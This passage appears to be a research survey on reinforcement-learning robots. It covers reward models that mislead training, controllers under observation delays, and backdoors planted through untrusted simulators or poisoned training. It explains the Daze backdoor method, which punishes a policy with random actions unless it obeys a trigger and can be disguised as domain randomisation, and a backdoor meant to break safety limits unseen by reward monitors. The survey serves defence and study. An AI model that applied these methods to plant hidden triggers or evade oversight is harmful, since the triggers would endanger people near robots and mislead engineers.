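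Models can score the same robot behavior differently when the instruction is reworded. In *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)*, Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2026) reworded the instructions for 2,390 real robot recordings about nine times each, leaving the recordings unchanged. When the rewordings described the goal instead of the action, or the reverse, general-purpose models gave 16% to 61% of recordings both passing and failing scores, depending on the wording. The figures for the two RoboReward models were 9% and 11%. A single rewording changed the verdict less often, in 5% to 26% of cases for the general-purpose models. Larger models and models that reasoned explicitly were not reliably more consistent. The models tested date from 2024 to early 2026, and newer ones may make fewer mistakes.

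False positives, which reward failed attempts, are the more dangerous errors. Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues (2026) trained a policy on a simulated nut-assembly task in *From Demonstrations to Rewards*. It collected more and more reward from a vision-language model without ever completing the task. On another task, their classifier recognised every success in a set of demonstrations but also classified as successes 26.1% of the clips in which the robot had not finished. If those rates held for whole attempts and a policy early in training succeeded 5% of the time, 83% of its rewards would be false.

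Something close to this happened on a real arm learning to move a bowl from a dish rack to a table. According to *Robometer* (2026), which introduced a rival reward model of the same name, RoboReward reported success 51 times during training, and 45 of those reports were wrong, often because the arm had picked up the wrong object. The policy still improved, from 20% success to 55%. With Robometer, which made 18 correct reports and no false ones, the policy reached 85%. On a harder task with two stages, RoboReward's false reports moved the robot on to the second stage too early, and the policy didn't improve.

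### Errors that training amplifies

Robometer's clean record did not carry over to other tasks. *CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) used it to train a simulated arm to open the middle drawer of a cabinet. Success rose by 10.2 percentage points, but the rate at which the arm opened the wrong drawer also rose, by 10.9 points. Training on the simulator's exact record of task completion raised success by 13.9 points and wrong-drawer failures by 1.6 points, the latter within the margin of error.

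Engineers could easily miss this because the success rate rose and Robometer was good at distinguishing successes from failures overall. Given a random success and a random failure, it scored the success higher 85% of the time. When the failure was opening the wrong drawer, that fell to 54%, little better than chance. The overall figure was still high because most failures were clumsy attempts that opened nothing.

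A standard result explains this. When training maximises reward while penalising departure from the starting policy, the ideal solution makes each attempt's new probability proportional to its old probability times e^(r/β), where r is the attempt's score and β is the strength of the penalty. At the start, 17% of attempts succeeded, with an average score of 0.64, and 14% opened the wrong drawer, with an average of 0.61. The other 69% must have averaged about 0.18. If every attempt scores its group's average and β is 0.5, the weights of the three groups grow by factors of about 3.6, 3.4 and 1.4. Successes then rise to 30% of attempts and wrong drawers to 23%, while the rest fall to 47%. After the actual training, 27% of attempts succeeded and 25% opened the wrong drawer.

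Luo and colleagues also tested the policies on a real arm, with 120 attempts for each kind of training. Wrong-drawer failures rose from 8.3% to 24.2% after training with Robometer, compared with 10.0% after training on true completion.

These experiments involved no attacker, but their errors differed from ordinary noise, which averages out. If a reward model consistently overrates a behaviour, training makes that behaviour more common, so the share of false rewards grows as the policy changes. This breaks the contextual-bandit guarantee's assumption that the corrupted rounds were set in advance. The model of Everitt and colleagues fits better because it ties corruption to what the robot is doing.

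An attacker can choose which action to favour and falsify its reward from the start, without waiting until the policy happens to reach an error. They might also exploit the reward model's weaknesses by placing a misleading object in view or rewording the instruction, which would not require tampering with rewards after the model issues them. None of these studies tried this.

### Defences for learned rewards

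The simplest defence is to set a stricter threshold for success in the reward model. *VLAW* (2026) found that plain yes-or-no answers too often classed failures as successes, so its reward model counts an attempt as a success only if the probability of "yes" exceeds 0.8. This substantially reduced false positives on 40 attempts that people had labelled.

Gumbsch and colleagues instead had a second model rewrite the instruction repeatedly, testing each version on a few demonstrations. On the task with 26.1% false positives, this eliminated them, but the classifier then recognised only 68.8% of true successes. This trade-off is usually worthwhile, because false positives can teach the wrong behaviour, whereas missed successes slow learning. The figures probably overstate the classifier's accuracy, since they come from the same three demonstrations used to choose the wording. A test on a real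 robot arm, which learned to put a lid on a pot, provides better evidence. After about 100 episodes, the policy succeeded about as often as one trained with a hand-written success test, and its success rate was 20% higher than with the original instruction.

Luo and colleagues propose a check before training, in which engineers run the starting policy, label its attempts and score them with the reward model. If wrong-object attempts score higher on average than the attempts they could replace, training will probably make wrong-object attempts more common. The check's prediction was correct in all nine of their studies, and in seven the researchers had made it before training. The check takes between 120 and 512 attempts, compared with 5,040 for one training run, so a person could do the labelling.

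They also found a fix. After each simulated attempt, the software returns every object the instruction doesn't name to its original place, renders the images again and scores them with Robometer, so opening the wrong drawer earns no reward. On the real arm, wrong-drawer failures fell to 10.8%, and the success rate didn't drop. The fix needs a simulator during training and assumes that nobody has used the simulator to plant a backdoor.

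### Range limits, spare sensors and human checks

Many engineers would reply that they already make the assumptions the theorem requires. They know the range of a sensible reward, they can measure the same thing in several ways, and people watch the robot. The results can be good. *A Vision-Language-Action-Critic Model for Robotic Real-World Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that a learned reward raised the success rate on four real-world tasks from about 30% to about 90% within 200 episodes, and to as much as 100% when people stepped in to help.

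Range limits work well against absurd values such as the 10 in the example, but they don't stop a false success, which is recorded as an ordinary 1. They also protect less as the true difference between actions shrinks. If two actions' average rewards differ by Δ, an attacker who corrupts the same share of each action's rewards must corrupt more than Δ/(1 + Δ) of them to make the worse action look better. The last column of the table shows how many randomly chosen rewards a person would have to check, at that share, for a 95% chance of finding at least one that is false.

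| True gap between the actions | Share the attacker must corrupt | Random checks needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 16.7% | 17 |
| 0.05 | 4.8% | 62 |
| 0.01 | 1.0% | 302 |

A car that makes ten decisions a second is often in the bottom row, because one slightly worse steering command makes very little difference. Range limits alone would then be weak protection, but 302 checks are still practical in a training run of many thousands of steps.

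Random checks work only if the reviewer has evidence that the attacker can't alter. A reviewer who watches a falsified video will approve the falsified reward. The checks must also continue throughout training, since a policy can learn to exploit an error that was rare at the start.

Redundant sensors fail when they share a cause of error. If three cameras feed one vision-language model, an error in the model can corrupt all three judgments of success. Three speed sensors on one compromised network can also all give false readings together. In both cases, more sources are corrupt than the q the designer assumed, and the majority vote gives the wrong answer. A wheel sensor and a satellite receiver with separate connections would be a better pair, with a human judgment as the third vote. Such a vote is easy to arrange for a quantity like speed or distance, but much harder for a task like tidying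 a kitchen, where the only practical judges are a person, who is slow, and an AI model of the kind that confused the drawers.

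## The view that delay is a modelling problem with known solutions

A late observation is usually easier to correct than a false reward, because it still accurately describes an earlier state. A controller that knows how old the observation is, and what it has done since, can often work out the current state. Control engineers therefore treat delay as a property of the machine, like mass or friction, that they can measure and design for. The Smith predictor, one of their standard tools, dates from 1957. *Residual Reinforcement Learning for Robot Teleoperation under Stochastic Delays* (Deng and Yang, 2026) describes how it simulates the machine forward in time to compensate for the delay, which requires accurate knowledge of both the machine and the delay. Many reinforcement learning methods for delay use the same principle but learn the model from data.

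### How delay makes a good controller unstable

Suppose a car is x(t) metres from the centre of its lane at step t. At every step the controller steers back by a fraction K of the offset it has measured. If the measurement is d steps old, the offset follows this rule:

x(t+1) = x(t) − K·x(t−d)

The offset dies away if K is between 0 and 2cos(dπ/(2d+1)). Above that limit the car swings from side to side, farther each time.

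| Delay in steps | Upper limit for K |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.618 |
| 3 | 0.445 |
| 10 | 0.149 |

If K = 0.8 and the car has been 1 metre too far right, the offset falls to 0.2 metres and then to 0.04 when there is no delay. With a delay of one step, the controller keeps correcting an offset that it has already removed, so the car overshoots to 0.76 metres on the left, comes back to 0.55 on the right, and gradually settles. With a delay of two steps, the swings grow, from 1.56 metres on the left to 2.15 on the right and then 3.2 on the left.

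One remedy is a smaller K. At K = 0.4 the car is stable with delays of up to three steps, but it responds more gently to every error. The other remedy is for the controller to store its recent steering corrections. If it adds the last two to a measurement that is two steps old, it gets the present offset, so K = 0.8 works as well as it did without delay.

### The augmented state and its cost

The augmented state applies this remedy to any reinforcement learning problem. With a delay of d steps, it consists of the last known state and the d actions taken since:

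( s(t−d), a(t−d), …, a(t−1) )

These items determine the probability of every possible present state, so older information adds nothing and the Markov property holds again. Katsikopoulos and Engelbrecht showed that the best policy for the augmented problem is also the best for the delayed one. The method also covers delayed actions. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) explain in *Reinforcement Learning via Conservative Agent for Environments with Random Delays* that only the sum of the delays in sensing, computing and acting matters for the decision.

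The augmented state can't recover the random disturbances that occurred during the delay. *Boosting Reinforcement Learning with Strongly Delayed Feedback Through Auxiliary Short Delays* (Wu, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which a random disturbance with standard deviation σ pushes the system at every step. With a delay of d steps, even the best policy misses its target by σ√(2d/π) on average, because its observations don't yet reflect the last d disturbances. If wind and bumps push a car sideways with a standard deviation of about 2 cm per step, the average error is 1.6 cm at a delay of one step and 3.2 cm at four.

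The augmented state also makes the problem much larger. With four actions and five steps of delay, there are 4⁵ = 1,024 possible action sequences, so a task with 100 states becomes one with 102,400. With ten steps of delay, it has more than 100 million states. A learner that keeps a table has to visit each entry many times. A neural network's input grows more slowly. A humanoid task in MuJoCo, a widely used physics simulator, has 376 measurements and 17 motor commands, so a delay of 20 steps adds 340 numbers to the input.

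Many augmented states are redundant, however. A robot may end up in the same place whether it steps left and then right or right and then left. Lee, Kim and Han (2026), in *Delayed Homomorphic Reinforcement Learning for Environments with Delayed Feedback*, proved that if the system has no randomness, a learner can merge all augmented states that lead to the same present state without losing anything. The merged task has no more states than the original task, so the 102,400 states shrink to 100 or fewer. With randomness the merging is only approximate, and they give a bound on the loss.

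### Memory, prediction and shorter delays

A recurrent network avoids the long list of actions by maintaining a summary that it updates with each new observation and action, so the designer doesn't have to decide in advance how much history to keep. Alves Neto lists the drawbacks: training has to store and process long sequences, the learning signal fades over long gaps, and results can depend heavily on how the software replays its records.

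A predictor estimates the present state so the policy can act as if there were no delay. Most learned predictors work one step at a time, starting each step from the previous estimate. *Directly Forecasting Belief for Reinforcement Learning with Delays* (2025) analyses how the errors build up. If the model adds an error of ε at each step and the system multiplies existing errors by L, the total after d steps can reach ε(1 + L + … + L^(d−1)). With L = 1.1, that is about 11ε after 8 steps and 201ε after 32.

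The paper's own method uses a transformer, the type of network behind language models, to predict all the missing states at once. This is also faster when delays are long, which matters because time spent on prediction adds to the delay. At a delay of 128 steps, two step-by-step predictors needed 15 and 27 milliseconds per decision, while the transformer took about 4 milliseconds at every delay.

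Wu and colleagues make training easier by learning the value of actions under a shorter, auxiliary delay and using those values to train the policy for the full delay. This is possible because every late state eventually arrives, so the software can reconstruct from its records what the learner would have observed with a delay of, say, five steps instead of fifty. Learning is fastest with an auxiliary delay of zero, but in a random environment this ignores some of the uncertainty that the real policy will face. On a noisy version of Acrobot, a simulated two-link pendulum, the best auxiliary delay varied irregularly with the real one, so a designer would have to find it by trial and error.

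López and Cruz (2026), in *Can Hindsight Critics Guide Delayed Actors?*, use the records differently. Their algorithm has a critic, a network that estimates how good each action is and is needed only during training. They give the critic the realigned states but the policy only the late observation. The finished policy needs no extra memory or predictor, which helps on a robot with a small computer.

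### Results at fixed delays

Most of the evidence comes from robots simulated in MuJoCo. Researchers usually scale scores so that 0 matches the performance of a random policy and 1 matches that of a policy trained without delay by SAC (Soft Actor-Critic), a standard algorithm for continuous control. Scores can exceed 1 because SAC doesn't always find the best policy.

In 2024, Wu and colleagues tested methods on nine tasks, with ten training runs per method. The table compares their method with SAC on the plain augmented state for five of the tasks. They set the auxiliary delay to zero in these tests.

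| Task | Plain, 5 steps | Plain, 25 | Plain, 50 | Auxiliary, 5 steps | Auxiliary, 25 | Auxiliary, 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher (arm) | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.86 | 1.03 | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| Hopper (one leg) | 1.02 | 0.13 | 0.04 | 1.07 | 0.86 | 0.72 |
| HalfCheetah (runner) | 0.35 | 0.04 | 0.12 | 1.07 | 0.71 | 0.74 |
| Ant (four legs) | 0.18 | 0.07 | 0.02 | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.48 |
| Humanoid | 0.13 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.98 | 0.25 | 0.10 |

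The augmented state is correct in theory for any delay, but SAC could seldom use it within a million training steps on the walking and running tasks. The auxiliary delay solved much of this problem, but not on the humanoid task, where a 25-step delay reduced the score by three quarters. A 25-step delay lasts 1.25 seconds in HalfCheetah, where each step is 50 milliseconds, and 0.2 seconds in Hopper, where each step is 8 milliseconds.

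In 2025, direct forecasting extended the range of delays that could be handled. Its average score on HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker2d (a two-legged walker) was 0.70 at a delay of 8 steps, 0.58 at 32 and 0.34 at 128. BPQL, a 2023 method equivalent to an auxiliary delay of zero, scored 0.78 at 8 steps but only 0.08 at 128. The direct method had the advantage of learning to predict from existing recordings without delay. When it had to learn prediction during the task itself, it scored only about 0.1 on each robot at 32 steps.

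With a delay of 128 steps, which is 6.4 seconds in HalfCheetah, the direct method still scored 0.41. This is probably possible only because the simulator is so predictable. A real robot acting on information six seconds old would meet bumps and slips that it could not infer from its own past actions.

The 2026 method of Lee, Kim and Han gives the best results at moderate delays. They trained it on six tasks, with five runs each, and compared it with five other methods. On average, it earned 94% of the undelayed return with a delay of 5 steps, 84% with 10 and 60% with 20. At 20 steps, BPQL earned 47% and SAC on the plain augmented state earned 15%. The new method was best on four of the six tasks at the two shorter delays and on all six at 20 steps. These figures average the returns over all of training, so they reflect learning speed as well as the quality of the final policy.

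They also added random errors to the motor commands, with a delay of 10 steps. Errors with a standard deviation of 5% of the largest command reduced the return by at most a tenth on the five tasks tested. Raising the standard deviation to 10% reduced the return by between 16% and 35%. Some of that loss would presumably occur without any delay, since noisy motors make walking harder.

López and Cruz reported less encouraging results in November 2026. They trained each method 20 times on eight tasks, with delays from 0 to 16 steps, and averaged performance over that range on a scale where 1 is the best single episode by any method. On HalfCheetah, SAC scored 0.03 when it ignored the delay, 0.19 with a list of past actions and 0.35 with a predictor. Adding the hindsight critic raised these scores to 0.24, 0.41 and 0.54. On Hopper, none of these three additions helped SAC, which stayed near 0.03.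 A different algorithm with a predictor scored highest, at 0.29. Their comparison did not include BPQL or the method of Lee, Kim and Han, which had kept three quarters of its undelayed return on Hopper with a 20-step delay. The choice of learning algorithm therefore seems to matter as much as the decision to model the delay.

All these methods assume that rewards reach the learner in the correct records, so they do not protect against the reward-delay attacks that Sarkar and colleagues describe.

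### Delays that vary

A method for fixed delays can fail badly when the delay varies, even if the average delay is shorter. In the direct-forecasting experiments on Hopper, BPQL scored 0.87 with a constant delay of 8 steps but only 0.20 when the delay varied evenly between 1 and 8 steps. Its score fell from 0.89 at a constant 32 steps to 0.07 when the delay varied between 1 and 32 steps. Direct forecasting lost much less, scoring 0.86 with delays of 1 to 8 steps.

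Lee, Kim and colleagues found a simple fix, which they call a conservative agent. The controller holds each observation until it reaches the maximum possible age, then uses it. If the delay varies between 1 and 5 steps, the policy always receives the state from exactly 5 steps ago, in the correct order. This turns a random delay into a fixed one, so any fixed-delay method will work. With BPQL, the average score over six tasks was 0.91 when the maximum was 5 steps, 0.81 at 10 and 0.48 at 20. The next best methods scored 0.63, 0.47 and 0.37. As the theory predicts, BPQL with held observations did about as well under random delays as ordinary BPQL did under a constant delay of the maximum length.

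Holding observations wastes the fresh ones. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning under Random Observation Delays* (2025) instead uses each observation when it arrives. A learned model estimates the present state and revises the estimate with every observation, including ones that arrive out of order. Late observations matter most when a single observation doesn't show the whole state, because an old camera image may contain something the latest one lacks.

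Only Deng and Yang ran their experiment on a physical machine. They made one Franka Panda robot arm copy another over a link with random delays. A recurrent network estimated the leading arm's current position 250 times a second, using delayed measurements and their ages. A conventional controller then calculated the motor torques, and a policy trained with SAC added a small correction. They trained the network and the policy entirely in simulation.

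With total delays between 90 and 290 milliseconds, the following arm was 3.7 cm off on average in simulation and 4.5 cm off on the real robot, with a maximum of 7.8 cm. In simulation, the average error was 10.0 cm for an earlier learned method and 67 cm for a conventional controller without prediction. Deng and Yang did not test either of these on the real arm. They also did not test their estimator without the learned correction, so it is unclear how much reinforcement learning contributed.

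Their simulations suggest that variation in the delay adds little error when the controller knows the age of each measurement. The mean error was 3.6 cm for delays of 170 to 210 milliseconds and 3.7 cm for delays of 90 to 290 milliseconds, both of which average 190 milliseconds. It rose to 5.0 cm for delays of 250 to 290 milliseconds. An error of 4.5 cm would still be far too large for surgery, one of the uses they mention for remote-controlled arms.

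### When the delay differs from the design

The engineers' case depends on three conditions. The delay must have a limit, training must include delays like those in service, and the controller must know how old its observations are. In the lane example, a controller that believes each measurement is two steps old adds its last two corrections to it. If the measurement is actually three steps old, K = 0.8 makes the car swing farther and farther, and the car is stable only if K is below about 0.68. Prediction still helps, since without it K would have to be below 0.445, but a controller tuned to make full use of an exact prediction has little margin for a wrong one. An attacker could cause this mistake about the measurement's age by altering timestamps, without adding any delay.

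Training on a wide range of delays partly protects a policy against a change in their distribution. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning under Random Observation Delays* reports that a policy trained on a wider range did much better when the delays in testing were shorter, and lost very little performance when they were longer. López and Cruz tested only constant delays, and warn that a policy without extra inputs would be too brittle for the variable delays of real networks.

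None of these benchmarks includes an attacker who chooses the delays, and random delays are a poor substitute. The lane controller without prediction, with K = 0.6, is stable at a constant delay of 0, 1 or 2 steps. Suppose an attacker holds back messages so that the newest measurement available is 0, 1, 2 and 2 steps old in turn. A car that starts 1 metre to the right moves to 0.4 metres on the right, then to 0.2, 0.8 and 1.04 metres on the left. The cycle then repeats in the other direction, and the swing grows by 4% every four steps. The car is unstable with an average delay of 1.25 steps, although it would be stable with a constant delay of 2.

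### Designing for the worst delay

Defenders can reply that the conservative agent already stops this attack. If the controller holds every measurement until it is two steps old, the attacker's pattern has no effect, and the car is stable because 0.6 is below the limit of 0.618. Any policy trained this way receives the same inputs whether chance or an attacker chose the delays, as long as every observation arrives within the maximum delay and has a correct timestamp. This is a stronger guarantee than good average performance under random delays.

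A conservative agent always performs as if the delay were at its worst. If observations are usually 5 steps old but occasionally 20, it has to wait for 20. In the tests by Lee, Kim and colleagues, raising the maximum delay from 5 steps to 20 lowered the average score from 0.91 to 0.48. A method that uses each observation on arrival could do better when delays are typical, but its performance would again depend on the order of the delays, which an attacker can choose.

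The limit is harder to choose when a network has rare but very long delays. Lee, Kim and colleagues suggest setting it at a high percentile of the delays and reusing the previous observation when a new one arrives later than that. If the limit covers 99% of delays and the controller acts ten times a second, it will reuse an old observation about once every ten seconds, which is probably harmless if the late ones are scattered. But an attacker could make a hundred observations in a row late, and the controller would then act on the same observation for ten seconds. Raising the limit protects against longer attacks but reduces performance further, and it doesn't help if an attacker blocks the signal entirely.

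## The view that frozen policies limit the danger

Late observations can disrupt any policy in use, but late or false rewards can harm only a policy that is still learning. On this view, most policies learn in a simulator, pass their tests and then run with fixed parameters. An attacker who reaches a robot or vehicle running such a policy in the field has no rewards to delay or falsify, so reward attacks are mainly a problem for laboratories.

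### What freezing protects

If Sarkar and colleagues had frozen their well-trained game-playing networks, the mistimed rewards that ruined them would have had no effect.

Freezing also keeps test results valid. If a policy completes 1,000 test runs without a failure, its true failure rate is below about 0.3% with 95% confidence, as long as the tests resemble its real work. If the policy changes overnight, that evidence no longer applies, and engineers have to test it again. With a frozen policy, they can store a digital fingerprint of the parameters and check that every machine runs the version they approved.

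Training in a simulator is easier to protect than training on a physical robot or vehicle. The simulator holds the exact position of every object, so a program can compute the reward without sensors or human judgment, and the training computer can stay offline. Freezing the policy does not protect it from false observations, which are a separate problem from corrupted feedback.

### Policies that learned in simulators

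*The Open Ant* (Lupu, Spieler and colleagues, 2026) describes simulation as still the predominant method in reinforcement learning research. Its examples include policies that learned in simulation before steering real balloons or controlling the plasma in a fusion experiment. Kris De Asis, a co-author, says in Global Times' *‘Robot kindergarten’ opens in Beijing, exploring self-learning beyond human-led training* (2026) that many of today's robots learn from human demonstrations, remote control or simulation, and that their behaviour is then largely fixed. Neither source gives figures for how common this is.

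Some of the best-known systems fit this description. Swift, the racing drone that beat champion human pilots in 2022, learned mainly in a simulator, and so did the software that flew the US Air Force's X-62A test jet in practice dogfights in 2023.

In November 2022, researchers ran learned controllers on 100 vehicles on Interstate 24 in Nashville to smooth stop-and-go traffic, according to *Field Deployment of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Based Variable Speed Limit Controllers* (2024), which calls it the largest field test of its kind. In *Traffic Smoothing Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Lichtlé, Jang and colleagues (2024) explain how they trained such controllers for the same highway. They trained the policy to save energy in a one-lane simulation that replayed recorded journeys, so no car had to measure a reward on the road. In simulation,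 the controller cut fuel use by more than 15% on journeys with many stop-and-go waves when only 4% of vehicles used it.

The policy used the speed and distance of the car in front, which most recent cars can measure, and information about traffic farther ahead, which has to come from outside the car. It still worked in simulation when the researchers removed the outside information. A frozen policy that can work without a remote data source gives an attacker one fewer channel to interfere with.

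Anyone who relies on freezing a policy needs to test it on the real machine, because good results in a simulator are not enough to approve it for use. Lupu and colleagues trained 2,304 policies for a simulated four-legged robot and tried ten of them on the real one. All ten walked in the right direction, but the one that did best in simulation ranked sixth on the real robot.

### Robots that learn from their own experience

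Some machines learn in the physical world, as Kendall and colleagues' car did in 2018. Lupu and colleagues built a robot, the Open Ant, that learned to walk from scratch in about an hour in all five trials with each of two algorithms.

Robot arms have moved furthest in this direction. *π*0.6* (2025) describes a vision-language-action model, a large model that turns camera images and instructions into robot actions. The model improved through its own attempts at making espresso, folding laundry and assembling boxes, and its failures fell by about half. In *Learning while Deploying* (2026), Wang, Li and colleagues had 16 two-armed robots practise eight tasks, such as restocking shelves and brewing tea, and pooled the robots' experience to train one policy. The fleet gathered about 60 hours of experience in four hours, and the policy reached an average score of 95%.

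*Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) extended this to as many as 96 robots. The researchers came from Tsinghua University and the companies Infinigence AI and AgiBot, according to Le Fil Robotique's *Tsinghua, Infinigence AI et AgiBot entraînent 96 robots réels à apprendre* (2026). The success rate on a phone-packing task rose from 79.2% to 98.3%. The Decoder's *Nvidia research shows robots that train themselves through AI coding agents* describes another project, in which AI agents ran the training at eight robot stations.

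| System | What supplied the reward | When the policy changed |
|---|---|---|
| 100-vehicle traffic trial | A simulation | Before the trial |
| Car of 2018 | Forward speed, until the safety driver took over | During training runs on the road |
| Open Ant | An overhead webcam that tracked the robot's progress | Continuously, as it walked |
| Espresso and laundry robots | People who labelled the attempts | Between rounds of practice |
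| 16-robot fleet | A success or failure label at the end of each attempt | While the fleet worked |
| 96-robot fleet | Operators who labelled each attempt | While the fleet worked |
| Eight robot stations | A checking program that an AI agent wrote | During the experiments |

The rewards for physical learning came from people, cameras and software, all of which can be wrong, and a single label can affect a lot of training. The 16-robot fleet's longest tasks took three to five minutes at 30 commands a second, so one label at the end determined the reward for 5,400 to 9,000 commands.

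The 96-robot system trains its policy to imitate successful attempts and uses failures only to decide which parts of those successes to practise more. This is not reinforcement learning in the strict sense, but the operators' labels act as a reward, and a false label could do harm out of proportion to its share of the data. The software takes up to three seconds of data recorded just before a failure and searches for similar moments in attempts labelled as successes. A failed attempt mislabelled as a success would contain closely matching moments, so the policy would probably practise that attempt's mistakes more than most other actions. Researchers could measure this effect by deliberately mislabelling a few attempts.

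The same system is well protected against delay. It sends each attempt and its label to the training computer in one complete record, so a delay cannot attach the label to a different attempt. The software also ignores the last third of a second of a failed attempt, partly because the operator may signal the failure late.

### From the laboratory to the workplace

These were mostly experiments that the developers ran, and the evidence from workplaces comes largely from company statements. Payne (2025), in *Agibot reinforcement learning in industrial robotics*, reported that AgiBot had installed a system on a pilot production line with the electronics maker Longcheer, where robots learn new skills within tens of minutes. AgiBot calls this the first industrial use of real-world reinforcement learning, and The Robot Report describes the line as active. Reimagine Robotics, a company founded by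 former Google DeepMind staff, has robots in manufacturing and electronics-disassembly plants, according to Evertiq's *Reimagine Robotics goes public with robots that ‘learn on the job’* (2026). Workers there correct the robots on the spot, which is a form of feedback whether or not the company uses reinforcement learning. AgiBot took part in the production line and both fleet studies, so much of the evidence for learning during deployment involves one company.

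Most policies therefore still seem to be frozen, but this is becoming less true of robot arms. One reason is that simulators still model contact and friction poorly. In the experiments at the eight stations, all three AI agents solved a block-pushing task in simulation, but two failed on the real robots. Another is that freezing a policy limits its performance. On the four longest tasks in *Learning while Deploying*, the policy scored 79% after training on stored data and 91% after further learning on the robots.

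Even a fleet that learns continually runs a fixed policy between updates, so engineers can keep most of the benefits of freezing by testing every new version before the robots receive it. But the 16-robot fleet received a new version after every 50 training steps, which is too often for anyone to test each one thoroughly, and a bad version would reach all the robots at once.

### A backdoor planted by a simulator

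The main objection to this view is that freezing a policy preserves whatever training put into it, including anything an attacker put there. *Beware Untrusted Simulators* (Rathbun, Lin and colleagues, 2026) showed that a simulator's developer could plant a backdoor, which is behaviour that appears only when the policy observes a chosen trigger. Many simulators only receive an action and return the next state, while the user's own program computes the reward. The attacker in this study therefore cannot see or change the rewards, and does not know what task the user will choose.

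The attack, called Daze, relies on random actions working badly in almost every task. Occasionally, the simulator adds the trigger to the policy's observations. If the policy responds with the attacker's chosen action, the simulator does not carry out that action and lets the task continue normally. If the policy does anything else, the simulator replaces its actions with random ones for several steps. The user's program correctly gives these random actions low scores.

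Suppose competent driving earns a reward of 1 per step and random driving earns 0.2. Ignoring the trigger then reduces the total reward by 6.4 over eight random steps, while obeying it has no penalty, so the policy learns to obey. Because the simulator never carries out the chosen action, the crash that this action would cause on a real road never happens in training.

Rathbun and colleagues proved that a policy that is optimal in the tampered simulator is also optimal for the user's original task and always obeys the trigger. The proof assumes that acting at random is never part of an optimal policy, which is true of most robot tasks. The result implies that better training makes the backdoor more reliable, and their experiments are consistent with this. On three standard simulated robots, policies trained with the PPO algorithm obeyed the trigger 92% to 98% of the time. Policies trained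 with TD3 scored higher on all three tasks and obeyed the trigger at least 99.5% of the time.

The table gives simulation results for PPO. The simulator showed the trigger in 1% of training steps. The policy counted as obeying if every command was within 0.2 of the attacker's target on a scale from −1 to 1.

| Simulated task | Trigger obeyed | Normal score with backdoor | Normal score without |
|---|---|---|---|
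| HalfCheetah (runner) | 92.4% | 1,628 | 1,736 |
| Hopper (one leg) | 94.1% | 2,322 | 2,085 |
| Reacher (arm) | 98.5% | −5.1 | −5.4 |
| Crossing an intersection | 92.3% | 227 | 238 |
| Carrying a ball on a plate | 93.2% | 393 | 441 |

The last two tasks are the most realistic because the trigger was an object in the camera's view, whereas in the first three it was an artificial signal added to the policy's input. The ball-carrying policy lost 11% of its normal score, the largest loss in the table, but its scores also varied a lot between training runs. An engineer with only the tampered simulator would not know what a clean policy should score and could easily attribute a loss of this size to chance.

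On four Atari games, the simulator showed the trigger in only 0.3% of steps, but the policies responded to it as intended 97.6% to 99.9% of the time.

### Backdoors on physical robots

Rathbun and colleagues then installed the last two policies on real robots, without further training. The trigger was a plus-shaped piece of foam hung from the ceiling. Without the foam, a small wheeled robot waited for another robot to clear an intersection and then crossed safely. With the foam in view, it drove forward and hit the other robot. The other policy ran on a Fetch research robot, which normally carried a ball on a plate to a table. When it saw the foam, it turned sharply left, crashed into a wall and dropped the ball.

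These demonstrations show that such a backdoor can survive the move from a simulator to a real robot. The evidence consists of videos and recordings of the robots' speeds, and the success rates for these tasks come only from the simulator. The real rooms were also almost identical to the simulated ones, with flat walls to hide background objects, so the test was much easier than a busy street would be.

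Huang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *When Backdoors Meet Partial Observability*, measured success rates on a physical robot. They trained a TurtleBot3, a small wheeled robot, to reach a goal while avoiding obstacles. Its policy used a camera and a lidar, a laser sensor that measures distances. The trigger was a printed patch on the floor, which appeared in the camera image but did not affect the lidar readings.

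With the patch in view, the robot did what the attacker had chosen, such as turning or driving at an obstacle, in 83.5% of trials. Without the patch, it reached its goal in 89.1% of trials, compared with 91.1% for a clean policy. The attacker had put the trigger into 5% of the training steps, choosing the ones with the most influence on learning. Raising that share to 15% increased the attack's success rate to 89.4%, but the robot then reached its goal in only 81.6% of trials without the patch, which would make the backdoor easier to notice.

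Older attacks did much worse on this robot. SleeperNets, a backdoor method from 2024, worked 100% of the time in the Atari tests of Rathbun and colleagues but only 21.3% of the time on the TurtleBot3. Success rates from simulation can therefore greatly overstate the danger to a real machine. Huang, Ye and colleagues attribute the poor results to the lidar readings, which change from run to run and make a fixed trigger unreliable. Their own method trains the policy on many versions of the patch, and its success rate fell to 43.4% with a single fixed pattern.

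The TurtleBot3 attack needs more access than Daze. Huang, Ye and colleagues assume an attacker who can alter only a small share of the training data, but their method also adds a separate training step that pushes the policy towards the attacker's chosen behaviour. A company that trains policies for others could add that step, but someone who supplies only a simulator could not.

### Other routes through the supply chain

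Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *PNAct*, consider a user who pays someone else to train a policy or downloads a trained one. They study safe reinforcement learning, in which the policy must earn rewards while keeping a separate measure of unsafe behaviour below a limit. Their backdoor aims to make the policy exceed that limit when the trigger appears, without lowering its reward, so that an engineer who monitors only the reward would not notice.

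A user who trains the downloaded policy further before using it might not remove the backdoor. If the trigger never appears in the new training, the algorithm gets little feedback that would change the policy's response to it.

Robots that learn in the physical world can inherit the same problem, because they usually start from models that have already been trained. The 16-robot fleet used parts of language and vision models that Google had released publicly, and the 96-robot fleet started from the robot model π0. There is no evidence of backdoors in any of these models. But learning on a physical robot adds a new source of risk, and the risk from earlier training remains.

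### How well the defences work

Freezing still has a real advantage, because these attacks are difficult. The attacker has to get into the supply chain before training and then place the trigger in front of the right machine, perhaps years later, whereas a reward attack on a robot that learns in use may need only one intrusion. However, placing the trigger can be as simple as leaving a printed patch on the floor.

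Rathbun and colleagues recommend simulators whose code users can inspect, either open-source or their own. Inspection would probably expose a crude version of Daze, since the code has to replace the policy's actions with random ones. But a careful attacker could disguise it as domain randomisation, the common practice of varying images, sensor noise and motor responses during training so that the policy can cope with the real world. A simulator that sometimes distorts the image and sometimes fails to carry out a command might therefore look normal.

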